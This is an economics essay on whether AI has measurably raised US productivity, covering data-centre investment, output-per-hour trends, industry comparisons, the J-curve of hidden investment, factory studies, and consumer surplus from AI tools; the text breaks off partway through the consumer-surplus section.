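Estimates that start from single tasks imply that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far. American workers' reported time savings imply a 1.2 percent gain in TFP, or about 0.3 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out. The same calculation with the smaller time saving from the customer-support trial gives about 0.1 points a year. Executives' estimate of the gain in sales per employee also comes to 0.1 points a year.

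People make much larger claims about the national figures. Some credit AI with a third or more of recent US GDP growth. Others point out that output per hour has grown about 0.7 points a year faster since 2022 than it did in the 2010s. The claims about GDP growth are mostly about building data centres, which raises GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Output per hour is a more direct measure of productivity, but many things besides AI affect it.

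### Building AI and using it

Large technology companies made capital investments of $245 billion in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Carpinelli and colleagues. They also collected claims about how this affected growth. The Harvard economist Jason Furman said that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. J.P. Morgan estimated that AI-related investment had added 1.1 percentage points to GDP growth, more than consumer spending had.

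An item's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate. Computing equipment and software make up about 4 percent of US GDP, and investment in them grew at an annual rate of about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2025, so they added about 0.8 percentage points to growth (0.04 × 20) before subtracting imports.

That subtraction is large because American companies buy most of this hardware abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make them, and imported servers come largely from Mexico and Vietnam. Subtracting imports lowers Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate for the first quarter from more than 1 point to about 0.3. Their estimates for the next two quarters are 0.6 and 0.2 points.

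| What the estimate counts | Period | Share of US GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| Technology investment, including imported equipment | First half of 2025 | About 70 percent |
| Technology investment minus technology imports | First half of 2025 | About 28 percent |
| Technology investment minus technology imports | First nine months of 2025 | About 15 percent |
| Value added by technology industries | First half of 2025 | About 40 percent |

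The 70 percent is an estimate by the research firm Evercore ISI that Carpinelli and colleagues cite. The 28 and 15 percent are their rounded contributions divided by GDP growth, though they put the nine-month share at around 20 percent. The last row uses the output of computer makers, data-processing companies and computer consultants. It includes services sold from equipment these companies already had, which investment figures don't include, but also a lot of work unrelated to AI.

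The claim that AI drives a third of growth was therefore fair for the first half of 2025, if "AI" means the whole technology sector. In the third quarter, technology investment net of imports contributed 0.2 of the 4.3 percentage points of GDP growth, or about 5 percent, while consumer spending contributed 2.4 points. A share of growth is also an erratic measure. In the first quarter of 2025, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent, so the technology sector's positive contribution was a negative share of growth.

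Economists at the Federal Reserve have since published a method that anyone can repeat with public data. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities, computer equipment, and net exports of computers and parts, which are negative because the country imports more than it exports. Some imported computers go to households rather than data centres, so they multiply the trade figures by the share of capital goods in trade in capital and consumer goods. On this measure, the categories added meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, but the amount varied widely by quarter because imports arrived in surges.

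Even a careful figure of this kind measures more than AI. The equipment category includes ordinary office computers, and the capital spending of the biggest AI investors includes warehouses. Only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025 was servers and networking gear. Soto and colleagues mention the option of extending the trend from before 2023 and counting only spending above it, though that becomes less reliable as the years pass. The figure can also be too low. Carpinelli and colleagues note that firms may record some AI servers as running costs rather than investment. The accounts may also miss part of the income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

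None of these shares estimates how much growth the country would have lost without AI. If nobody had built the data centres, some of the electricians, power and borrowed money used for them would have gone to factories or apartment blocks instead. Estimating the lost growth requires a model of the whole economy, whereas Carpinelli and colleagues describe their approach as mechanical accounting.

An empty data centre adds as much to GDP in the year it is built as an identical one full of customers, so investment is not evidence of productivity either. In later years, statisticians count both as part of the country's stock of equipment and assume that each provides services in line with its cost. The empty one produces nothing, so it lowers TFP.

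Carpinelli and colleagues expect the data centres to raise GDP again by selling computing. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building, power supply and cooling. Cloud companies were quoting rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for one, and running it costs about $0.2 million a year. At those prices, a rack in constant use earns back its cost within a year. Carpinelli and colleagues conclude that annual sales of AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment does.

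That conclusion depends on their assumption that final users buy most of the services. Foreign customers and labs that train models count as final users. An American bank that rents the rack to run a staff chatbot is not a final user, so its rent raises GDP only if the bank produces more. As more computing goes to ordinary businesses, the effect on GDP depends more on whether AI makes them more productive.

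### The pickup in output per hour

In an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson reviewed American productivity figures. Output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s, roughly half as fast as in the boom of 1995 to 2004. It jumped and then fell during the pandemic. Syverson thinks this was mostly a statistical illusion, because the mix of people at work changed and firms varied how intensively they used their staff and equipment. Since mid-2022, output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year.

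The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives similar figures for nonfarm businesses, with productivity growing 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so recent growth is normal by American standards and the 2010s were unusually slow. If whatever held productivity back in the 2010s has gone away, that might explain the pickup without a new technology.

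In the latest quarter, the third of 2026, output per hour was 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, in line with the trend since 2022. It rose about 1.2 percent from the previous quarter, an annual rate of 4.9 percent, which was the highest since 2020. Output grew at the same annual rate while hours did not change.

Statisticians also revise quarterly figures by more than any plausible AI effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put growth in the third quarter at 3.6 percent. It lowered its figure for the first quarter of 2026 by half a point, to 0.3 percent, then later raised it to 0.8 percent. It raised its second-quarter figure by 0.7 points, to 2.1 percent. A single quarter's figure is therefore poor evidence of whether AI has affected productivity.

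Annual figures are steadier, but average growth depends on the starting year. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the St. Louis Fed's database of economic statistics, shows that output per hour rose 2.0 percent in 2021, fell 1.6 percent in 2022, then rose 2.3 percent in 2023, 3.0 percent in 2024 and 2.2 percent in 2025. Growth averaged 2.5 percent a year from 2023 through 2025. Including the 2022 decline lowers the average to 1.5 percent, the same as in the 2010s.

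The best starting year is 2019, because it comes before both the pandemic jump and the fall that followed. Productivity growth averaged 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, so the pickup still appears with a fair starting date. The 2.5 percent figure is less reliable, because measuring from the bottom of a dip makes later growth look faster.

### Taking out capital, effort and the mix of workers

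Output per hour can rise because each worker has more equipment, because firms use better-qualified workers, or because the same people and machines produce more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) splits growth into these parts for private nonfarm businesses.

| Average percent a year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
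| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Remainder: more equipment and better-qualified workers | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

TFP accounts for 0.4 points of the 0.7-point pickup between the two longer periods. But TFP growth nearly halved in 2025, when AI use was growing quickly. Over the same year, the share of work hours that Americans reported saving with AI rose from about 1.4 to 2 percent.

Equipment for AI contributed little to productivity growth before 2025. In 2024, capital input grew by 2.7 percent, and all information processing equipment accounted for 0.3 points of that, less than in 2019. Since capital's share of income is roughly 40 percent, this equipment added about 0.1 points (0.3 × 0.4) to the 3 percent growth in output per hour. Software and research, including much unrelated to AI, contributed more.

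The 2025 figures cover the first big year of server purchases, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates its preliminary capital figure from six broad asset types instead of the usual 90. Servers go out of date quickly, so each dollar invested in them has to earn more per year than a dollar invested in longer-lived equipment such as forklifts. Grouping the two together probably understates capital growth, which would overstate TFP growth. More detailed data could therefore lower the 0.8 percent figure for 2025.

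A claim that AI raises labour productivity can include the effect of the servers, but a claim about TFP cannot.

The official TFP figures don't adjust for how hard people and machines work. If a restaurant's usual staff serve 80 customers in an evening instead of 50, output per hour and TFP both jump, though neither the kitchen nor the staff's skills have changed. The San Francisco Fed publishes a version of TFP that adjusts for this. Its *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026) shows that adjusted TFP and output per hour rose together just after the pandemic, but output per hour has grown faster since.

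They also use the data so far to estimate the probability that the country has entered a long period of high productivity growth. Their statistical model assumes that productivity growth moves between long periods with a high average and long periods with a low one. At the end of 2025, the probability was 57 percent based on output per hour, but only 21 percent based on adjusted TFP.

Abdelrahman and Foerster find the 1990s somewhat reassuring. When they gave the model only the data up to 1997, both probabilities were rising, and the one based on output per hour was higher, as it is now. A long boom followed, but this is only one episode, and they don't count how often a similar pattern appeared without a boom following. Even a probability of 100 percent would mean only that growth was high, not that AI caused it.

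Changes in who works can raise average productivity too. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, The Nightly's reprint of an article from *The Economist*, points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed workers from relatively low-productivity work such as farming and construction. A sharp fall in temporary jobs has had a similar effect. Suppose 90 hours of work produce $80 each and 10 hours produce $40 each, for an average of $76. If two of the $40 hours disappear, the average rises about 1 percent, to $76.73, even though the remaining workers produce no more per hour than before.

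The nonfarm figures exclude farming, but construction and temporary work can affect them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts for workers' age, education and sex, which captures some of this effect but misses any difference in output between workers of the same type in different industries. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026*, which puts the current trend at 2.5 percent a year, also raises immigration as a complication. None of these sources estimates how much of the pickup comes from immigration.

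### Whether the timing fits

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, one of the economists behind the customer-support study, is the best-known advocate of the view that AI is lifting productivity. The aggregate figures give that view some support. According to the San Francisco Fed, the US economy grew by around 2.5 percent a year over the three years to early 2026 while employment hardly grew. Language models spread through offices during the same period. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a $400 bet between Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon on productivity growth this decade. Brynjolfsson called it "more of a reputational bet".

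The bet's outcome won't show whether AI is responsible, because the decade began almost three years before ChatGPT came out. The current pickup doesn't show it either. Syverson dates its start to mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, when spending on AI was still tiny compared with the economy. Syverson points instead to changes that match the timing of the pickup. As the pandemic eased, Americans switched jobs and started businesses at higher rates, both of which tend to move workers to more productive firms.

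Carollo and colleagues also trace the pickup to earlier causes, but they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They think it is already speeding up research and that most of its effect on jobs is still to come.

The timing argument rules out AI as the original cause of the pickup, but AI could still be helping to sustain it. Growth that began with job switching and new businesses might have faded by 2024 or 2025 without AI. Syverson allows for this, noting that investment in AI was clearly visible in national statistics by 2025 and that the longer the faster growth lasts, the more plausible it is that AI is contributing.

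If AI had taken over, though, TFP growth should have held up or risen as more people used it. According to FRED, it fell from 1.6 percent in 2023 to 1.5 percent in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Frey's verification tax could explain part of the slowdown. But the slowdown is weak evidence against an AI effect, because TFP growth can change by 0.7 points from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to technology. A change of that size would hide a contribution of 0.1 to 0.3 points from AI.

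### How many years it takes to detect an effect

A short calculation shows how long economists would need to watch the national figures before they could see an effect of a given size. Annual productivity growth varies around its average, and the standard deviation measures how widely. If growth has a standard deviation of s points and the years are independent of each other, an average over n years has a standard error of s ÷ √n. By convention, an effect counts as detectable if it is at least twice the standard error. Rearranging gives

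years needed ≈ (2 × s ÷ effect)²

Annual growth in output per hour at private nonfarm businesses had a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points from 1988 to 1999 and about 1.8 from 2021 to 2025, according to the official series, which FRED publishes back to 1987. The table gives the years needed at each level of volatility.

| AI's effect on annual growth | Calm years (s = 1.3) | Turbulent years (s = 1.8) |
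|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | About 680 | About 1,300 |
| 0.3 points | 75 | 144 |
| 0.7 points | 14 | 26 |
| 1.0 points | 7 | 13 |
| 1.5 points | 3 | 6 |

Detecting an effect of 0.3 points, the upper end of what the task-based estimates imply so far, would take 75 calm years with this method. Even if AI had caused the entire 0.7-point pickup, detecting it would take 14 calm years, or until about 2036 counting from the end of 2022. Detection within three calm years would require a gain of 1.5 points a year, which is more than almost any published forecast.

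The formula understates the number of years needed, for two reasons. First, an effect exactly twice the standard error has only an even chance of passing the test, because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. An 80 percent chance of detecting the effect requires about twice as many years. Second, the formula assumes that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, but in practice they estimate that rate from earlier years. If they use the 12 years from 2007 to 2019 and growth was as variable then as in the 1990s, the estimate is uncertain by 2 × 1.3 ÷ √12, or 0.75 points either way. Even many more years of data after AI's arrival could not then distinguish a 0.7-point effect from an error in the baseline.

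The formula is too strict in one respect. Productivity swings often reverse, as the pandemic jump did when productivity later fell, so an average over many years is steadier than the formula assumes. This could considerably shorten the time needed to detect the larger effects, but a 0.1-point effect would still be undetectable.

National productivity figures do not yet show a clear AI effect, which is what we would expect whether AI has added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth or nothing. A very large effect, such as 3 points a year, is unlikely because productivity grew only 2.5 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, unless it would otherwise have been falling.

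### Comparing industries

Economists can learn more by comparing industries. Booms and recessions affect most industries at the same time, so subtracting one group's productivity growth from another's removes much of that effect. If AI raises productivity, it should do so most in information, finance and professional services, where many firms use it, and least in construction, mining and restaurants.

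Industries that use more AI have faster productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller 2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin, compares each industry's growth in output per hour between late 2023 and mid-2025 with the share of its firms that reported using AI. Where that share was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster. Differences in AI use accounted for 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries.

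That result is too large to be believable as a causal effect. About 10 percent of American firms used AI in this period, by the Census Bureau's old definition, so AI would have been adding about 2 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, which is almost all of the growth there was. A more likely explanation is that industries such as software and data processing had fast productivity growth long before they used AI. Highfill and Samuels calculate that output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year in AI-intensive industries between 1998 and 2021, compared with 1.2 percent in the others.

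The better test is whether productivity growth has sped up more in AI-heavy industries than in the rest. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI and found that each group's productivity trend had stayed much the same over time. They regard a widening gap between the groups as one sign to watch for.

Çakır Melek and Miller ran a version of this test. They calculated how much each industry contributed to national productivity growth, which depends on the industry's size as well as its own productivity growth, and compared the period since mid-2022 with the 2010s. AI use explained only about 3 percent of the variation across industries in how much their contributions changed. For example, manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use less AI.

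They also found that the pickup came from a narrow part of the economy. When they ranked industries from the smallest contribution to the largest and added them up, the total stayed below zero until they had included industries that produce 64 percent of value added. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. These industries also led in the 2010s, but their contributions have nearly doubled on average. Çakır Melek and Miller point out that early concentration is compatible with a technology that is still spreading. However, retail's large contribution doesn't fit that explanation well, because retailers report little use of AI.

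Retail also strongly affects Syverson's comparison. He compared the change in each sector's contribution to productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI, weighted by employment. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors with more AI use, but the relationship was weak enough to be a coincidence. When he left out retail, the correlation more than doubled and was much less likely to be due to chance.

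Syverson calls leaving out retail "treading on thin statistical ice", and he is right to be wary, because with so few sectors, dropping the one that fits the theory worst will nearly always make the theory look better. A fairer check would drop each sector in turn and report all the results. There might be a good reason to treat retail separately, such as a shift to online shopping that would have happened without AI, but that would need its own evidence.

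Highfill and Samuels at the BEA report the strongest result in favour of AI. They classed the quarter of industries with the highest AI use in 2022 as AI-intensive, then compared how growth in those industries changed after the end of 2021 with the change in other industries. TFP growth in the AI-intensive industries was about 2 percentage points a year higher than the comparison predicts, and growth in output per hour was about 1 point higher.

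| Average growth, percent a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–23 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Output per hour, AI-intensive industries | 2.9 | 3.0 | +0.1 |
| Output per hour, other industries | 1.2 | 0.0 | −1.2 |

Growth in output per hour hardly increased in the AI-intensive industries. Nearly the whole gap opened because productivity stopped growing in the other industries, which also accounts for about 40 percent of the TFP result. The method assumes that events such as the reopening after the pandemic affected both groups equally. But office work had fallen less than work in hotels, restaurants and airlines, so the reopening probably affected the two groups very differently.

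A result this large is also hard to reconcile with how few firms used AI. Only 5.2 percent of companies used it in 2022, including those that had only tested it. Even if the firms using AI produced a tenth of an industry's output, AI would have had to raise their TFP by 20 percent a year to add 2 percentage points to the industry's growth. Most of the period also came before language models were common at work, so any real effect would come largely from older tools, such as software that forecasts sales or recognises images.

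Highfill and Samuels tested whether their result held when they identified AI-intensive sectors by ranking them on AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. This replaced just one sector in the group, educational services, with finance and insurance. The estimated effects on TFP and output per hour were still positive but no longer statistically significant. Their data end in 2023, and they describe the findings as preliminary. The standard error of the TFP estimate is 0.6 points, so even in this comparison, an estimated effect below about 1.2 points a year would not be statistically significant by the usual rule.

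More recent figures cover the information sector (which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres), where an effect should be easiest to see. The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker in the sector rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the economy as a whole. Output per worker there has grown by an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, so the latest rise was about 6 points above average.

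The information sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but in the figures behind the blog's graph, its output per worker in early 2024 was about $585,000, compared with $143,000 overall. The sector therefore produces about 7 percent of the country's real output. Six extra points of growth in the sector would add as much as 0.4 points to national growth in output per worker, more than the task-based estimates imply for AI in the whole economy.

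Some of that 0.4 could come from AI making the people who write software and run computer systems more productive. But output per worker also rises when firms cut staff while their sales hold up, and real output in this sector depends heavily on the deflator. The sector also includes many of the companies that sell AI and the computing it runs on. Çakır Melek and Miller found that the sector's recent contribution had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications to data processing, hosting and publishing. A data centre that rents out chips to run chatbots has very high output per worker even if the chatbots don't make their users more productive.

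Economists also had to separate makers from users when they studied the computer boom. Research that Highfill and Samuels review concluded that the production of information technology was the dominant source of TFP growth in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, and found little evidence that computers raised TFP in the industries that only used them. Highfill and Samuels don't attempt the same separation for AI, because the main companies that make it also sell many other things. Until someone can separate AI's makers from its users, fast growth in the information sector is better evidence that AI has become a large business than that it has made other businesses more productive.

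## Allowing for gains that arrive years after the spending

A company that retrains its staff and redesigns its work around AI pays for this now and benefits later. National accounts record the wages it pays but not the better way of working it gets in return. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows that this omission makes productivity look too low in the early years of an important new technology and too high later. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J. People who expect large gains from AI often cite the J-curve to explain why the statistics don't show them yet.

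### A worked example

Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group compares two uses of the same employees. If they build an office, the national accounts count the building as investment, which is part of output. If they spend the same time reorganising the company, the accounts record their wages but no output, although the company may benefit from the new organisation for years. Economists call assets like the new organisation intangible capital.

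Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a year and make 100 units of its product. For three years, they spend four of those hours each year redesigning their work around AI, so they make 96 units. If the redesign is worth the four units they gave up, the firm's true output is still 100 units a year, but its recorded output is 96. After three years, it has an unrecorded asset worth 12 units. The staff then return to spending all 100 hours on the product, the new process adds 3 units a year, and recorded output rises to 103.

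| | Before | Years 1 to 3 | From year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the accounts | 100 | 96 | 103 |
| Output including the redesign | 100 | 100 | 103 |
| TFP according to the accounts | 100 | 96 | 103 |
| TFP with the hidden asset counted as capital | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Since the staff always work 100 hours, the first two rows also show labour productivity. The accounts understate it by 4 percent in the first three years. From year 4 the accounts are correct, because the staff do make 103 units in 100 hours.

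The accounts also understate TFP in the first three years, but from year 4 they overstate it. The 3 extra units come from an asset the firm paid for, just as it would pay for a machine. The accounts don't include that asset, so the 3 units show up as TFP.

This assumes that the asset has to earn 25 percent a year (3 units on 12) just to cover its cost and wear. If 15 percent were enough, the asset would account for 1.8 of the 3 extra units, and the other 1.2 would be a true gain in TFP.

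Measured growth is wrong only in the years when the redesign starts and ends. Measured labour productivity falls 4 percent in year 1, when actual productivity is unchanged, and rises 7.3 percent in year 4, when actual productivity rises 3 percent. In years 2 and 3, measured growth is correctly zero, although the measured level is too low. Hidden investment therefore holds down measured growth year after year only if it keeps increasing.

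The example also shows why a dip alone proves little. If the redesign fails, the accounts show 96 units for three years and then 100. Until year 4, nobody can tell from the accounts whether the firm is building something useful or wasting four hours a year.

A 2018 draft by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson gives a general formula for the error:

understatement of TFP growth = hidden investment per recorded dollar × recorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

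Suppose firms spend 1 percent of GDP on AI equipment and software, and each dollar comes with two dollars of hidden investment, such as training. If the spending grows 30 percent a year and the stock of equipment and software grows 10 percent, the gap is 20 points, and the official figures understate TFP growth by 2 × 0.01 × 20, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If spending then levels off while the stock still grows 10 percent a year, the official figures overstate TFP growth by 0.2 points. Once spending and the stock grow at the same rate, the error in growth disappears, even if firms are still investing heavily in training.

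### Electric motors and computers

The best-known precedent is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the computer in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Many factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

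According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, US productivity grew less than 1.5 percent a year in the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. Economic growth doubled in 1915 and stayed high for ten years. Steam took nearly 50 years to raise measured productivity.

Measurement error accounts for only part of such a delay. David explains that many owners put off rebuilding because their old factories still worked well enough. While they waited, they made no hidden investment and the gains didn't exist yet, so the low productivity figures were correct. The J-curve applies only to the period when owners were paying for the change. The forecast that AI's gains are still to come may be right, but it doesn't imply that today's GDP is understated.

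Computers are the other standard precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years from then until economists reached a consensus that computers had contributed a great deal to US growth. By that time, economists attributed more than a quarter of growth to producing and investing in information technology.

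Part of the change was in the statistics. In 1996 BEA adopted a method of calculating real GDP that accounts for shifts in what people buy, which mattered because buyers were moving quickly towards computers. In 1999 it began counting software as investment, which it had previously treated as a running cost. In the late 1990s, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made more use of price indexes that adjust for improvements in computers and added the services of computer equipment to its productivity data.

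Highfill and Samuels also credit newer data, new research and a real acceleration in the production and use of computers. Chips began to improve faster, and firms bought more of them. The TFP gains appeared mainly among computer makers rather than the users who reorganised around computers, so the boom is a weaker precedent for the J-curve than people often assume.

### How large past errors were

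Hidden capital doesn't appear in company accounts, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from share prices. If a firm buys a dollar of computers and investors then value the firm at several dollars more, the difference may be the value of the training and reorganisation that went with the computers. A 2002 study they cite found that each dollar of computer equipment went with up to about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. The 2018 draft found $2 to $3 of market value for each dollar of research and development.

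Using this approach, they calculated that the true level of US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official one because of hidden capital connected with computer hardware and software. If the error had built up evenly, it would have lowered measured TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over 50 years, or about 0.6 points a year over 25 years. Errors of this size are as large as most published forecasts of AI's effect.

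The error can also last a long time. In a talk also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) showed that the error from hardware had built up over almost 50 years and that the first half of that J-curve was over.

The share-price method is a weak point because investors may value a firm highly for its lack of competition, or because they are too optimistic. Well-managed firms may also buy more computers, in which case the method attributes the value of good management to the computers. These problems would be especially serious for AI companies, whose share prices depend heavily on hopes about the future. The estimate also requires an assumption about how many dollars of hidden investment go with each recorded dollar of AI spending. In the example above, raising that number from two to nine would raise the error from 0.4 to 1.8 points a year.

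### Does the J-curve excuse any result?

Syverson warns that even a long period of slow productivity growth would not show that AI has no effect. That is true, but a defender of AI could then attribute any disappointing figure to hidden investment and treat any later rise as that investment paying off. Fruits and Stout note that flat national figures are consistent with either a small effect or an economy that is still adjusting, and that economists haven't settled which is right.

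Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own results show that the theory doesn't explain everything. In the 2018 draft, research and development was associated with a lot of hidden capital but caused almost no error in TFP, because firms had increased their research spending steadily for decades. The draft also found that hidden capital could not explain why US productivity growth slowed after 2004, because including it made the slowdown larger.

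Anyone who uses the J-curve to defend a claim about AI should be able to say how much hidden spending there is. For hidden investment to mask 0.3 points of growth a year for three years, firms would have to raise it by 0.3 percent of GDP each year, so that by the third year it was 0.9 percent of GDP higher than at the start. If all of that increase were staff time, and labour is 60 percent of GDP, it would take 1.5 percent of all work hours, or 36 minutes of a 40-hour week.

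That much retraining and redesign would take about 30 hours a year for every worker. This is possible, since American workers say they spend more than 6 percent of their hours using generative AI. But it would cost far more than the roughly $300 per employee that finance executives planned to spend on AI in 2026. Their figure may leave out the time of a firm's own staff, so a survey that asked about those hours would be a useful test.

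The J-curve also implies that measured TFP growth will exceed true growth once hidden investment has levelled off and the new assets are in use. If firms stopped increasing their spending on AI and on introducing it, and TFP growth still stayed low for years, the most likely explanation would be that much of the spending was wasted.

The prediction needs a date to be testable, because historical delays of 25 to 50 years are consistent with almost any outcome. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects AI to show up in the productivity data in five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. Messer has spent a decade building AI at a software company, so he has an interest in the outcome. He doesn't say what date he is counting from, but if it is ChatGPT's release, the gains should appear between late 2027 and late 2030.

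Claims about the J-curve also have to be consistent with claims about current productivity. Someone who credits AI with the pickup in productivity since 2022 can argue that unmeasured investment is hiding AI's gains only if the true gains are larger than the pickup.

### A test in American factories

The J-curve implies that firms adopting a technology should look worse at first and better later. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested this with US Census Bureau data on manufacturers. A 2021 survey asked plant managers whether they used AI for six purposes, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and whether they used specific technologies, such as machine vision. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use. They also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms, using an earlier survey and the firms' performance records.

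A one-standard-deviation increase in a plant's AI-use index was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, after controlling for plant size, other digital tools and many other differences. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, which is evidence against the explanation that struggling plants were more likely to try it.

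A second method gave a loss of about 44 percent. It applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on their AI skills, and McElheran and colleagues don't regard it as typical. A loss that large would threaten the survival of most factories, so the 1.33 percent estimate better describes the average plant. That smaller loss would barely show up in national statistics. US manufacturers' sales equal about a quarter of GDP, so losing 1.33 percent of TFP at every plant would lower national TFP by about 0.3 percent, possibly over several years.

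The study also found direct signs of reorganisation. Plants using AI held more half-finished goods, which act as a buffer when a production line is changing. They also bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants had the largest TFP losses, about half of which came from dropping management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets.

In the worked example, the firm's true output never falls, because the redesign is worth the units it gave up. But McElheran and colleagues think the losses in the factories were mostly real disruption rather than mismeasurement. A plant that spends time learning to use AI is still investing, whereas one that abandons a good management system is destroying an intangible asset. National accounts don't record that loss as a fall in the capital stock, just as they didn't record the asset when the plant built it.

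Over the following years, early adopters grew faster. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell 1.5 percent.

These figures fit the J-curve, but they probably make the recovery look better than it was. They cover only the businesses that survived, and those that AI damaged most may have closed. The 2 percent gain is in labour productivity, and the extra robots could have produced some of it without any rise in TFP. The researchers also don't know what year each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't say how long a dip usually lasts.

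The gains may also appear at different plants from the losses. In companies that used AI at some of their plants, the plants that did not use it had about 40 percent higher labour productivity, by the same method that gave the 44 percent loss. This figure is probably as unrepresentative as the 44 percent. But if one plant loses productivity while learning to use AI and the company's other plants copy what works, a study of single plants will overstate the company's loss.

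This study used a 2021 survey, and none of the AI it covered was a language model. The tools mostly made predictions, such as when a machine would fail. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* quotes McElheran as saying that "AI isn’t plug-and-play". That is true of a system that controls a production line, but a chatbot subscription is much closer to plug-and-play.

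So far, firms using language models show little sign of a dip. Executives in the Yotzov and Baslandze surveys reported small average gains, and the online retailer in Fang and colleagues' experiments sold more without changing its other inputs. One possibility is that these tools need little reorganisation, so firms have made little hidden investment that could explain the weak national figures. The other is that most firms haven't started reorganising, in which case the dip is still to come and should appear first at companies that rebuild their work around AI agents. Researchers could check this by recording when each firm starts reorganising and following its TFP for several years, including firms that close.

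## Putting a value on AI tools that cost users little or nothing

Some gains from AI will never appear in GDP because free personal use involves no sale. Economists try to value this use by asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI.

In the best-known estimate for AI, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) calculate that American users gain $172 billion a year from generative AI beyond what they pay for it. They scaled this figure up to the whole country from answers to a single yes-or-no question in an online survey of 1,908 AI users.

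### Seven offers and a curve

In March 2026, the researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month in exchange for a sum picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each person saw only one offer. Someone who turns down $50 must value a month of AI at more than $50, and someone who accepts it must value the month at $50 or less.

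Willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment a person would take to stop using a tool. It already subtracts the subscription price, because a subscriber who stops also saves the fee. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that tracks the surveys, therefore treats the answers as consumer surplus. This reasoning fails when an employer pays for the subscription, because the user saves nothing by stopping.

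About 270 people saw each offer. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the share who accepted at each price, using a standard statistical model called a logit. Rearranged to show refusals, the curve is

share who refuse p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ m)^β)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and β measures how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The median in March was $11.48.

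The mean value is the area under the curve showing the share of users who value a tool at or above each dollar amount. Suppose three users value a tool at $3, $2 and $1 a month. All three value it at $1 or more, two at $2 or more, and one at $3. Adding the shares at each dollar gives 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 = 2, so the average value is $2 a month.

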